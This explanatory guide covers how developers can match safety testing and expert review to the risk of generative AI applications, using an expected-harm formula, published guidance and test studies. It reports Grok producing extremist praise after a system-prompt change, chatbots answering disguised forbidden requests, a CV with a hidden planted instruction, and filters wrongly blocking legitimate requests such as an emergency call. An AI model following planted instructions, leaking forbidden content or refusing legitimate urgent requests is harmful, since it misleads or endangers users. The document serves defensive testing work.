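# Matching safety testing and human review to the risk of a generative AI application

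## The guidance, its terms and a simple formula for risk

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce a plausible answer to whatever text it receives. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies sell access to their models, and other developers use them to build products such as a chatbot for a bank's customers, a tool that drafts letters or a study aid for nursing students. Such a product is called an application, a term that includes its instructions, filters, data sources and interface, as well as the people who work with it. Any application can produce a harmful output, meaning a text that would cause harm if someone read it, believed it or acted on it. Before release, the developer therefore has to decide how much safety testing to do and whether to arrange expert review, in which a qualified person checks each output and can correct or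 stop it before anyone acts on it.

The companies that sell models tell developers that the amount of safety testing and human review an application needs depends on its breadth, stakes and audience size. Breadth is the range of inputs the application accepts and of outputs it can produce. Stakes are how serious and how reversible the harm from a bad output would be, and who would bear it. Audience size matters partly because more users usually means more varied users. This advice is reasonable but imprecise, and a developer setting a budget needs some way to weigh a narrow tool with high stakes against a broad one with low stakes.

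### Why a tested model is not enough

Most published safety scores describe models, but the public uses applications. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that determines how to compute with them. Under its definitions, an AI system also includes an interface and the configuration that connects the parts. The system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's message) and any documents that the product searches are therefore outside the model. Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, a model likewise needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

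The developer controls most of these added parts, and a few lines in one of them can undo much of the safety work. On the night of July 7, 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released an update to Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. The update restored outdated instructions, including ones not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. Grok began to echo extremist posts, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reported that xAI blamed the system prompt, not the underlying model. This is xAI's account of its own failure,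 but the specific lines it published make the account fairly easy to believe.

A Shanghai court decided a similar question about blame in September 2025, when it convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a subscription chatbot app, of producing obscene material for profit. The developers had argued that the ability to write sexual content came from the third-party model they used. According to Sun and colleagues, the court looked instead at how the developers had changed the system prompt, configured the safety constraints and designed the interaction, and it treated those choices as evidence of intent.

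In both cases, instructions pushed the model in a bad direction. Harmless additions can also make answers less safe. Many applications search a set of documents for passages related to the user's question and give them to the model along with the question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Developers use it to keep answers factual. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, first without any documents and then with the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia, and had another model classify the answers. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without the paragraphs and 9.2% with them. The rate of unsafe answers changed markedly for eight of the eleven models. Harmful paragraphs explain only a little of this. Only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained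 a harmful answer, and Llama-3-8B still answered unsafely 7.9% of the time when the set was safe. One model turned a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on using GPS to evade pursuit.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, ran a more controlled version on five small open models, choosing the documents themselves so that search quality could not distort the result. All five models gave the most unsafe answers when one of the documents contained the answer to the harmful question. When the documents covered the same topic but lacked the answer, three models gave unsafe answers at roughly their original rate or below it. Phi-4's rate rose slightly, and Qwen-2.5's also rose but stayed far below its rate when a document contained the answer. The models behaved most safely when the documents were unrelated to the question. An and colleagues' finding that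 harmless documents can make a model less safe therefore seems to hold for only some models.

The two studies do agree that a score for the bare model is a poor guide to the safety of the same model with documents attached. Qwen-2.5 was the third safest of the five models by itself, but the least safe when given a document that contained the answer. The percentages, including the 9.2%, are not reliable estimates for a current application, because the models are all small or old and the experiments left out the filters and safety instructions that a commercial product would normally have. The evidence gives developers a reason to test again after adding retrieval, but supports little beyond that.

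Testing the model is still useful. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* replies to an essay in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that safety is not a property of models. It makes the sensible point that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the product or its setting. Data from An and colleagues support this. The ranking of their models from safest to least safe stayed mostly the same after they added documents, and many of the questions that drew unsafe answers from a model alone did so again with documents. Starting from a safe model therefore helps, but the developer still has to find out how the added parts affect its safety.

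An application's purpose would affect its risk even if its parts did not. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on their work at Microsoft, points out that the same model carries much greater risk when it summarises patient records in a hospital than when it serves as a creative writing assistant. The type of harm that matters can also differ, as *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) shows with two examples from a team that tests chatbots for Singapore's government technology agency. A maker of aerospace parts cannot accept a wrong technical figure, though it may not worry about hateful text. The operator of a companion chatbot can tolerate the occasional invented fact but not a hateful message to a lonely user. A general test of the model would give both companies the same score.

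*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) names the two kinds of work. Upstream safety concerns the model apart from any particular use, for instance whether it will explain how to make a bomb. Downstream safety is the older engineering practice of assessing a system where it will operate, as engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. The developer of an application inherits whatever upstream work the model's maker did and has to do the downstream work.

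### Google's guidance

Google publishes safety guidance for developers who use the Gemini API, the interface through which their software sends text to Google's Gemini models and gets text back. It recommends four steps:

1. Understand the safety risks of the application.
2. Consider adjustments that would reduce them.
3. Do safety testing appropriate to the use case (what the application is for, who uses it and what they do with its outputs).
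4. Ask users for feedback and monitor use.

In the first step, Google asks developers to consider how likely a harm is and how serious it would be, and to study their users and anyone else the results might affect. They can do this through interviews, surveys or watching how people use similar products. The adjustments in the second step range from filters and limits on the number of queries to a drop-down list of inputs known to be safe. Google compares choosing among them to triaging bugs in a software project. Developers repeat the second and third steps, adjusting and testing until performance is good enough. Google includes the fourth step because it accepts that no amount of testing guarantees perfection.

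The most relevant passage is under step three, where Google compares a haiku generator that people use for fun with a tool that helps law firms summarise legal documents and draft contracts. The haiku generator is likely to pose less severe risks, but a wider variety of people may use it, which increases the potential for deliberate attacks and for innocent inputs that lead to harmful text. Google adds that if experts check an application's outputs before anyone acts on them, people might consider it "less likely to produce harmful outputs" than the same application without review. Google had already published this passage in the same words by April 2024.

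The guidance makes four claims about risk. The first, which appears under the adjustments, is that narrower tasks, such as extracting keywords from a text, often pose a lower risk. Google suggests that a developer who planned to generate whole email replies could limit the tool to expanding an outline or offering alternative phrasings. The second is that an application needs more care when its errors would do more damage, so a generator of factual essays has to guard against misinformation more than a generator of fiction does. The third is that a more varied group of users causes a wider range of problems. The fourth is that expert review lowers the risk.

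Google's wording of this last claim is slightly inaccurate. A lawyer's review can reduce how much harmful text reaches a client, but it doesn't make the application less likely to produce that text. This distinction determines where review belongs in a risk calculation, though it leaves open whether the lawyer notices the errors. Google's definition of safety is also too narrow for its own example. It covers avoiding harm to users, but the person harmed by a faulty contract summary is usually the firm's client, who never used the tool.

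The haiku comparison is useful because the law firm application poses more severe risks, while the haiku generator involves more variety. Google does not say which factor should count for more, or by how much. Its guidance gives no number of test cases and no passing score. It advises developers to set minimum acceptable levels before they test, but leaves the levels to them. Google Cloud's parallel guidance for business customers also advises testing as the use case requires, and says more firmly that there "must be meaningful human supervision" where an application could materially affect individual rights. Among other providers, Anthropic attaches requirements to certain high-risk uses, and OpenAI advises human review of outputs.

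Google recommends two kinds of test. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of inputs that a developer runs through the application and scores against a measure of safety chosen in advance. It makes it easy to compare two models or successive versions of an application, but it covers only the harms that its makers thought of. Adversarial testing, also called red teaming, is a deliberate attempt to make the application fail. People or another language model search for inputs likely to produce harmful text. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that this takes more human effort than a benchmark, but it can find kinds of harm that nobody had listed.

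### A formula for expected harm

The four claims are easier to weigh against each other inside one expression. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how large its consequences are. For an application that people use many times, with a reviewer who may stop some of the errors, that becomes:

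**expected harm = uses × probability of a harmful output × (1 − catch rate) × severity**

*Uses* is the number of outputs over some period. If 200 lawyers each ask for ten summaries a month, that is 2,000 uses a month. The period can be any length, but it has to be the same for every application in a comparison.

*Probability of a harmful output* is the share of those uses in which the application produces a text that would cause harm. If 20 summaries in 2,000 leave out a clause that matters, the probability is 1 in 100. It has to refer to the inputs that real users send. The 9.2% for Llama-3-8B is instead a rate on questions the researchers picked because they were harmful. Suppose that one in 1,000 questions from an application's actual users is of that kind, and that the other 999 never lead to a harmful output. The probability is then 0.001 × 0.092, or 92 harmful outputs per million uses.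 At the model's rate without documents, 0.3%, it would be 3 per million. An automatic filter that blocks a text before anyone sees it lowers this probability, so the filter should not be counted again under review.

*Catch rate* is the share of harmful outputs that reviewers find and then stop or correct. If reviewers stop 16 of the 20 bad summaries, the catch rate is 80%. The other 20% get through, which is the "1 − catch rate" in the formula. The rate depends on how many errors reviewers catch, not how much they read, so a lawyer who reads every summary but misses half of the errors has a catch rate of 50%. Without review, the rate is zero. The same gain in catch rate removes a larger share of the remaining harm when the rate is already high. Going from 80% to 90% halves the harm that gets through, while going from zero to 10% removes only a tenth of it.

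*Severity* is the average harm from one harmful output that gets through. If fixing a missed clause costs a client $5,000 on average, the severity is $5,000.

Here are the two products from Google's comparison with numbers filled in. The numbers are invented and serve only to show the arithmetic.

| | Haiku generator | Law-firm summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per month | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Probability of a harmful output | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
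| Catch rate | 0% | 80% |
| Harmful outputs that get through | 100 | 4 |
| Severity | $5 | $5,000 |
| Expected harm per month | $500 | $20,000 |

On these figures, the law-firm tool does forty times as much harm as the haiku generator, although the haiku generator lets through 25 times as many harmful texts. Without its reviewers, the law-firm tool would do $100,000 of harm a month. However, the ranking depends on the severity assigned to a bad haiku. Raising it from $5 to $200, which would be reasonable if a few bad haikus reach people in distress, would make the two products equally harmful.

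The table also shows which term each of Google's claims affects. Stakes set the severity, and expert review sets the catch rate. Breadth raises the probability, because an application that accepts more kinds of input can go wrong in more ways. A larger audience means more uses, and a more varied one can also raise the probability. The bottom of the table gives an estimate of the residual risk after safeguards and review. NIST defines residual risk as the risk that remains after treatment.

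### Limits of the formula

The severities of different harms are hard to compare. A missed contract clause can be measured in dollars, but there is no agreed price for a poem that mocks someone's religion. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that harm of this kind is highly subjective and that assessing it takes a detailed policy. Probability is also hard to estimate, because one cannot count harmful outputs without deciding what is harmful. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had three automatic safety classifiers judge the same answers. On questions about financial crime, Google's ShieldGemma flagged 0.8% of answers as unsafe and the Allen Institute's WildGuard flagged 23.0%. This is probably because the four policies they applied with ShieldGemma cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content, but not fraud. A developer of a banking assistant who chose the wrong classifier could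 misjudge the probability of harm by a factor of almost thirty. It is often better to calculate the risk separately for each kind of harm and leave the results in their own units.

An average also hides rare disasters. An application that causes a thousand harms of $100 each in a year has the same expected harm, $100,000 a year, as one that causes a single harm of $1 million about once in ten years. The first will get complaints every week and its developer can fix it, while the second will show no harm in about nine years out of ten. If the rare harm is a death, many people would reject the second application however low its average harm. Google's advice to look at the worst results in a test set as well as the mean helps only if the test set contains the bad case. Averaging over people causes a similar problem, since an application can be harmless to most of its users but steadily harm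 a small group, including people who do not use it.

The last difficulty is that the developer wants the formula in order to decide how much to test, but the formula needs a probability that only testing can supply. Google's steps have the same problem, because they assess likelihood in step one and run the tests in step three. Even when a red team finds an input that produces harmful text, it may not know how often that input, or others like it, would do so again. NIST warns that measurements early in a system's life may differ from later ones, and that laboratory results may differ from results in real use. Goh and colleagues therefore treat their first test results as a baseline for improvement, and they add that a perfect score does not mean zero risk.

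The first estimate therefore has to be provisional, and a range is more honest than a single figure. Before any testing, the developer of the law-firm tool might believe only that the probability is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20. With the other figures unchanged, expected harm is then between $2,000 and $100,000 a month. That range is too wide to justify a release, but it shows that a first round of tests is worth paying for. The more tests the developer runs, the more the range narrows. The developer then recalculates the expected harm, and has to do so again whenever the instructions, the documents or the model change.

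## Breadth of the task

Google advises that narrower tasks often carry less risk, which three tools that a developer might build for office email can illustrate. The first extracts keywords from a message. It takes a single kind of input and returns a short list of words that should all appear in the message, which a few lines of ordinary code can check. That check prevents the tool from making up a refund policy, though the tool may still pick useless words or repeat an insult that the sender wrote.

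A tool that rephrases a sentence has more freedom. The new sentence has to mean the same as the old one, and small changes matter. If "we may refund you" becomes "we will refund you", the company has made a promise. A person can spot this by reading the two sentences side by side, but a simple program can't.

A tool that writes an email from scratch has to choose the facts, the tone and what to offer. It might invent a delivery date, admit legal liability or disclose another customer's address. Many replies to the same complaint would be acceptable, so testers can't compare the output with a single correct answer, and reviewers have to know the company's policies and the customer's history.

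A narrow task has fewer kinds of input, fewer possible outputs and a clearer standard of correctness. The clearer standard also reduces the human work needed for testing. A developer can run the keyword tool on 10,000 messages overnight and have a program mark the results, but a person has to read the emails, or at least check the work of the model that reads them.

### Counting the test cases

Breadth also multiplies the number of situations to test. A rough count is:

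**tasks × user groups × languages × kinds of harm**

If the keyword tool has one task, two groups of users, one language and three kinds of harm to look for, there are 1 × 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 combinations, or 120 test cases at 20 per combination. If the email writer handles eight tasks (such as complaints, invoices and job applications) for four groups of users in five languages, with six kinds of harm, there are 8 × 4 × 5 × 6 = 960 combinations, or 19,200 test cases. A new feature also requires more additional testing in a product that is already broad. One more language adds 120 test cases for the keyword tool and 3,840 for the email writer.

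Real test sets grow in the same way. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots stick to their purpose. It used 3,351 off-topic questions, each in three languages and adapted to 21 chatbots, for a total of 211,113 test inputs per model. Goh and colleagues turned 1,600 basic prompts into 33,600 by inserting them into templates that attackers use.

The multiplication can overstate the work, because some combinations make no sense and others matter little. Goh and colleagues would not test a biology tutor for giving medical information, since it is meant to answer such questions. It can also understate the work, because one request can fall under several headings. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 real, hand-labelled exchanges with one company's chatbots. More than one company rule applied in nearly half of the exchanges, and the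 chatbots made errors in 29.0% of these, compared with 9.4% of the exchanges where only one rule applied.

Requests that involve several rules may be harder in other ways, so Liu and colleagues also ran a paired test on simulated companies. Five models failed 2% to 4% of the time when each rule was tested separately, and 16% to 49% of the time when one request involved the same rules together. A developer who tests one rule at a time will therefore probably underestimate the failure rate.

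### Intended and actual breadth

The count above uses the intended breadth, the tasks the developer had in mind. The actual breadth is everything the application will do for a user. In ordinary software the two are usually close, because a program can do only what someone wrote code for. A language model can translate, write programs and discuss divorce law before the developer adds anything. *Beyond Jailbreak* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a change in the developer's job from building capabilities to restricting them. If a product has a free-text box connected to a general model, users can ask it anything, and it will usually try to answer.

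In early 2025, the Chinese social network RedNote quickly added a translator based on a language model for the American TikTok users who were arriving. According to Zhang and colleagues, users found that they could get around the translator's limits and make it do other tasks. Misuse of this kind mainly costs the provider, which pays for the extra computing. But a translator that follows any instruction can also give medical or legal advice, and its developer is unlikely to have tested it for that.

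Zhang and colleagues then measured how common the problem is. They took the 50 most popular applications on each of four platforms where people publish chatbots and similar tools: OpenAI's GPT Store, ByteDance's Coze, Baidu's AgentBuilder and Poe. One was no longer available, which left 199. They asked each application general questions, such as how many seasons there are in a year, and gave it tasks that belonged to other types of application. A language model judged whether each task had succeeded, and it was right in 94% of the 300 cases that people checked. Of the 199 applications, 172 answered the general questions and 144 could do tasks from at least 15 of about 20 categories.

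Extra tools further widened the range of tasks that applications could actually perform. Applications in the GPT Store came with web search and image generation by default, so many of them could make pictures whatever their purpose. On AgentBuilder, 117 applications, including one for divorce counselling, had a map tool they did not need, probably because their developers had forgotten to remove it.

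These figures measure breadth rather than harm, because an answer outside an application's task, such as the number of seasons, can be harmless. They also come from public platforms where anyone can publish an application in minutes. Of 11,176 AgentBuilder applications with public instructions, 43% had no limits on what they should do. A bank would probably be more careful, so evidence from chatbots explicitly instructed to stay within their purpose is more useful to it.

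### How well chatbots keep to their instructions

Lei and colleagues gave each of their 21 chatbots a system prompt that set out its role, what it could and could not do, and examples of good refusals. They then asked it exam questions on unrelated subjects. In a harder version, another model rewrote each question to look like a request the chatbot was meant to handle, while asking for the same information. The table gives the results in English for six of the models.

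| Model | Answered on-topic questions | Refused plain off-topic questions | Refused disguised off-topic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

All of these models have newer successors, so the differences between them matter more than the exact rates. With the same instructions, one model kept almost entirely to its purpose and another answered nearly every disguised question. A developer who switches to a cheaper model should therefore repeat the tests. Answering one disguised question can also make a model more likely to answer plain off-topic ones. A human-resources chatbot built on Llama-3.3 refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions at the start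 of a conversation, but only 53% just after it had answered a disguised one.

An algebra exam question is easy to recognise as off-topic for a clinic's chatbot, but a question about how much medicine to take is harder because it is close to what the chatbot is for. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *COMPASS*, tested such requests with 5,920 queries to the chatbots of eight simulated organisations. For instance, a car maker's chatbot was not supposed to discuss competitors, and a healthcare provider's was not supposed to recommend doses. The seven models handled more than 95% of plainly allowed requests correctly but only 13% to 40% of plainly forbidden ones. GPT-5 did worst, at 13%, although it had refused 98.4% of the plainly off-topic questions from Lei and colleagues.

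Part of this gap may come from the scoring. Choi and colleagues counted a response to a forbidden request as correct only if it declined and kept to the rules, so a chatbot that avoided the forbidden part but still said something useful would fail. Still, the gap is large enough that nearby requests are probably much harder to refuse. Answering them is also more dangerous than correctly answering an unrelated question about algebra, since a wrong dose from a clinic's chatbot can injure someone.

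Newer models still have trouble with requests that mix an allowed part and a forbidden one. On tests where the chatbot had to answer one part and leave out the other, Liu and colleagues found error rates of 13% for GPT-5.5, 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 46% for DeepSeek-V3.2. They also sent 90 mixed requests to the live chatbots of three American cities, Tampa, Denver and Seabrook, which got 44 wrong. Both unnecessary refusals and forbidden answers counted as errors.

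Liu and colleagues designed the requests to cause errors, so residents of those cities should not expect a wrong answer half of the time. In a comparison on two models, tests made with their method caused errors 32% of the time, compared with 4% for tests that a model wrote from the company rules alone. A developer who writes only obvious tests could easily conclude, wrongly, that a chatbot stays within its purpose.

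### Restricting an application and testing the restrictions

The most reliable restrictions remove the free text box. If users choose from a drop-down menu of 30 requests instead, the developer can test every request, several times each because the model's answers vary. Someone may still be able to bypass the menu by sending text directly to the software behind it, so that is worth checking too.

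A menu does not help much if the application also reads documents, because a document can contain instructions. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a CV with a hidden command to describe the candidate as the most qualified so far. In 2,790 tests with similar misleading text, six small open models gave wrong results 24% to 36% of the time. Tests for a menu-driven application that reads documents should include documents with planted instructions.

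Fixed formats and fixed sequences of steps also work well to keep an application to its task. Zhang and colleagues tested an IQ test on Coze that took every user through the same ten questions, and an application on Poe that produced an image whatever the user typed. Applications that failed the general questions because of restrictions like these rarely did tasks outside their own category. A developer can test a fixed format by sending requests that invite a different kind of answer and having a program reject any output that breaks the format. A form with a "comments" field needs more attention because the model can write anything there.

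Most chatbots need a text box, so their developers rely on filters and instructions. An input filter reads the request first and decides whether the application should handle it, reject it or send it elsewhere, which is how *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) frames the problem. Choi and colleagues put a small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, in front of their chatbots as a filter. These are the shares of requests that the GPT-5 chatbots handled correctly with and without it:

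| Type of request | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly allowed | 99.8% | 94.7% |
| Allowed, but resembles a forbidden request | 96.6% | 37.2% |
| Plainly forbidden | 13.0% | 96.7% |
| Forbidden and disguised | 3.3% | 54.2% |

The filter solved most of the problem with plain requests but blocked many legitimate ones. In one allowed request from the test set, someone whose colleague had collapsed clutching their chest asked for the emergency cardiac unit's phone number and the right entrance for the ambulance. A filter that blocks this as a request for a diagnosis could do more harm than the answers it was meant to prevent. Tests of a filter therefore need both legitimate and forbidden requests that are easy to misclassify.

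A developer can build a test for off-topic messages before the product has any users. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, had GPT-4o write pairs of system prompts and user messages, half on-topic and half off-topic, and trained a small classifier on some of them. On about 17,000 pairs kept aside for testing, the classifier caught 99% of the off-topic messages (its recall), and 99% of the messages it flagged were off-topic (its precision). GPT-4o with instructions alone had a recall of 97% and a precision of 94%.

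The classifier will perform worse in real use than those results suggest. The test messages came from the same source as the training messages, and recall fell to 0.74 on a separate set of harmful prompts. Half the test messages were also off-topic, a larger share than in real traffic. Suppose that only 200 of 10,000 requests are off-topic. At the rates from the test, the classifier would catch 198 of them but also block about 98 legitimate requests. About a third of the requests it blocked would therefore be legitimate.

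An output filter checks the answer instead of the request, so it can catch an off-purpose answer to a harmless-looking question. A general safety filter is not enough for this, because the filter has to check answers against the limits of the particular application. Goh and colleagues give the example of a refund chatbot that answers a message about self-harm kindly and safely, when the company wanted it not to respond to such messages at all.

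A safety test also has to check the whole answer. In tests by Choi and colleagues, more than 60% of the failures by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on disguised requests began with a refusal and then gave the forbidden content. A test that searches for "I'm sorry" would count these failures as successes.

Refusal instructions are the easiest restriction to add, but their effect is the least predictable. Zhang and colleagues added limits to the instructions of an application that had none. On AgentBuilder, the number of types of out-of-scope task it would do fell from 15 of 21 to 3, but the reduction across platforms and models ranged from 5% to 80%. Choi and colleagues found that a stronger instruction to refuse made almost no difference, probably because their instructions already contained the rules. With GPT-5, correct handling of plainly forbidden requests went from 13.0% to 12.2%.

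Where an instruction is placed may matter more than how strongly it is worded. Lei and colleagues added a reminder after the user's message, telling the model to go back to its system prompt. This raised Llama-3.3's refusals of disguised questions from 4% to 85% and hardly affected its on-topic answers. With the same reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered only 57% of on-topic questions, down from 97%. Wording that works on one model may not work on another, so the developer has to test for wrongful answers and wrongful refusals together, including late in a conversation.

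### Narrow applications that can still do serious harm

An application can stay within a narrow purpose and still make dangerous errors. A dose calculator for a children's ward, for example, is about as narrow as an application can be. A nurse picks a drug from a menu, types the child's weight and gets back one number. If the dose is 15 mg per kilogram and the child weighs 8 kg, the right answer is 120 mg. A misplaced decimal point gives 1,200 mg, which is on topic and in the correct format, so a filter for scope would let it through. If the nurse enters the weight in pounds, the dose will be 2.2 times too high even though the arithmetic is correct.

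Errors are easier to find when the task is narrow. If a language model calculates doses for 50 drugs and 300 possible patient weights, a program can check its answers for all 15,000 combinations against the correct formula. But that program could also calculate the doses, so there is little reason to leave the arithmetic to a language model.

A contract summariser also has only one task, but it is harder to test because its input can be any contract and its output is free text. If a summary leaves out a clause that automatically renews the contract for five years, every sentence in it may still be true, and a check that each statement appears in the original would not detect the omission. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) counts the omission of critical facts as an error and treats advice outside an application's purpose as a separate risk.

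The developer can check for omissions by testing the application on contracts for which a lawyer has already listed the clauses that a summary must mention. The developer can also insert an important clause at different places in an otherwise ordinary contract and count how often the summary includes it. Both methods require more tests when the contracts are more varied, even if the product is labeled as performing a single task.

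## Stakes of the output

A missed contract clause and a tenfold overdose can both come from a tool with a single task, but the overdose is far worse. Stakes depend on how severe the harm is, whether anyone can undo it, how soon someone would notice the error, and whether the person harmed chose to take the risk. The table applies these four components to four bad outputs.

| Bad output | Severity | Can anyone undo it? | When would someone notice? | Did the person harmed choose the risk? |
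|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clumsy or tasteless poem | Usually trivial | Yes, by deleting it | On reading it | Usually, because the user asked for a poem |
| A wrong refund policy | Tens or hundreds of dollars | Yes, if the company pays | When the company rejects the claim | Only partly, because the customer trusted the company |
| A missed renewal clause | Thousands of dollars | Only before the deadline for cancelling | Perhaps years later | No, the client may not know about the tool |
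| A tenfold overdose for a child | Injury or death | Sometimes, with early treatment | Before giving it, or once symptoms appear | No |

The components affect one another. Suppose a contract renews for five years unless the client cancels by a certain date, and the summary omits this. Cancelling in time costs almost nothing, but missing the date costs $50,000. If clients notice the omission in time 90% of the time, the average harm is $5,000, the severity assumed earlier for the law-firm tool. If they notice in time only half the time, the average harm is $25,000, even though the summary is the same. The harm from many errors therefore depends largely on whether someone is likely to notice them in time to correct them.

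With a drug, that can be a matter of hours. The 15 mg per kilogram in the earlier example is a usual dose of paracetamol (acetaminophen). A large overdose often causes few symptoms on the first day, but the antidote works best within about eight hours, so a parent who waits for the child to look ill may wait too long. A nurse who knows that 1,200 mg is more than the usual adult dose can prevent the harm.

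Slow discovery also increases the number of people harmed. A shop whose chatbot gives 40 customers a day the wrong refund deadline will have misled 80 people if it finds out after two days and 1,200 if it finds out after thirty. The shop can't rely on customers to report the error, because a wrong deadline looks just like a right one until they claim a refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told a passenger that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket, but the airline refused his claim. Money could repair this harm, but the passenger had to bring a case before a tribunal in British Columbia, which ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$812.

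The formula for expected harm leaves out whether people chose the risk. A $5,000 loss counts the same whether it falls on the user who decided to rely on the tool or on a client who had never heard of it. Many people would accept a risk for themselves that they would not impose on someone else, so a developer could reasonably set a lower limit on expected harm to people who had no choice. Telling people they are dealing with AI helps, but it doesn't always give them a choice. A job applicant who learns that software ranked her usually can't ask for a different kind of assessment.

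### Anthropic's high-risk uses

Developers rarely have to judge stakes from scratch, because model providers and governments have already classified many uses. Anthropic classifies uses of its Claude models, and its list has changed a good deal in three years. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) required businesses that gave consumers legal, medical or financial advice to have a qualified professional review the advice first and to disclose their use of AI. It prohibited automated decisions about individuals' credit, jobs and housing. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) allowed such decisions with the same two safeguards and listed seven high-risk fields: law, healthcare, insurance, finance, employment and housing, academic testing and admissions, and journalism.

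Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* explains that some decisions may have significant consequences for individuals and require specialised expertise. The need for expertise affects how soon someone would notice an error, since most patients, for example, can't tell that a dose is wrong.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in the version in force since November 12, 2026, lists 11 areas: legal, medical, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits and services, and legal status and adjudication. Anthropic now describes which acts count in each area. These include ranking applicants and setting someone's shifts or pay in employment, and recommending a dose or interpreting a person's symptoms to advise on treatment in medicine.

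A qualified person must "meaningfully review" an output of this kind, with authority to change it, before it reaches someone who might rely on it or before anyone uses it to carry out a decision. The reviewer must have the training or experience to evaluate the output, plus a licence where the law requires one for the activity, and remains responsible for the result. The business must also clearly tell the people who receive the advice, or who are the subject of the decision, that AI helped to produce it, though it need not name Claude. Anthropic sets no number of tests and no acceptable error rate for these uses, so it relies on review rather than testing as the safeguard for high stakes.

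Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) clarified that the requirements applied when outputs were consumer-facing, "and not for business to business interactions". This left it unclear whose stakes counted when, for example, one business sold another a tool that ranks job applicants. Only the employer reads the ranking, but the applicant may be rejected because of it. The 2026 policy no longer contains that wording, and the requirements now depend on whether an individual receives the advice or is the subject of the decision, which clearly covers the applicant.

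The requirements probably still don't cover a badly summarised contract that loses a company money, because a company is not an individual. They don't cover a refund chatbot either, although Anthropic separately requires every consumer-facing chatbot to disclose that it is AI. Of the four outputs in the table, only the wrong dose clearly requires expert review.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* kept the two duties for high-risk uses but changed which uses trigger them. The company presented the update as mostly a clarification, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, reports its position that the duties have not changed. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, notes that automatically published news is no longer on the high-risk list. An automated article that wrongly names someone as a suspect can do severe and lasting harm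 to a person who never chose the risk, so this change is hard to justify by the stakes alone.

One new exception does follow the stakes closely, because it lets a business act without human review only when a recommendation is wholly in the individual's favour. It covers four situations, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a public benefit, and applies where the law permits. A reduced payment still needs review. The insurer that chose to use the software bears the loss if a claim is wrongly paid, while the patient bears it if a claim is wrongly refused. A developer can apply this idea by sending only refusals to a reviewer, which leaves more time for each.

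### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's federal government classifies systems by a score instead of a list. Its rules cover software that makes, or helps officials make, administrative decisions, which are those that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Private developers will usually encounter these rules only when selling to a federal department, but the rules are unusually explicit about reversibility.

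Staff fill in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire, before a department builds such a system and again before it goes live. Its 65 risk questions are worth at most 169 points, and the percentage of those points that a system scores determines its level. The next table combines the percentage bands with the requirements in the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

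| Level | Score | Typical effects of a decision | Outside experts who review the system | Who may make the final decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | None | Software | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | Likely reversible and short-term | At least one | Software | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | Hard to reverse and ongoing | At least one | A person | The department's deputy head |
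| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | At least two | A person | The Treasury Board |

The outside experts examine the system once before launch and do not check each output. A department can also meet this requirement by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The government amended the directive on June 24, 2025, to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to its page *Progress on AI in government*. The details in the last three columns may therefore have changed, but the type of outside review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the level, according to the assessment tool's May 2026 page. A department must involve more people if its system is rated Level IV, but testing and monitoring are baseline requirements at every level, and the level does not specify how many more cases to test.

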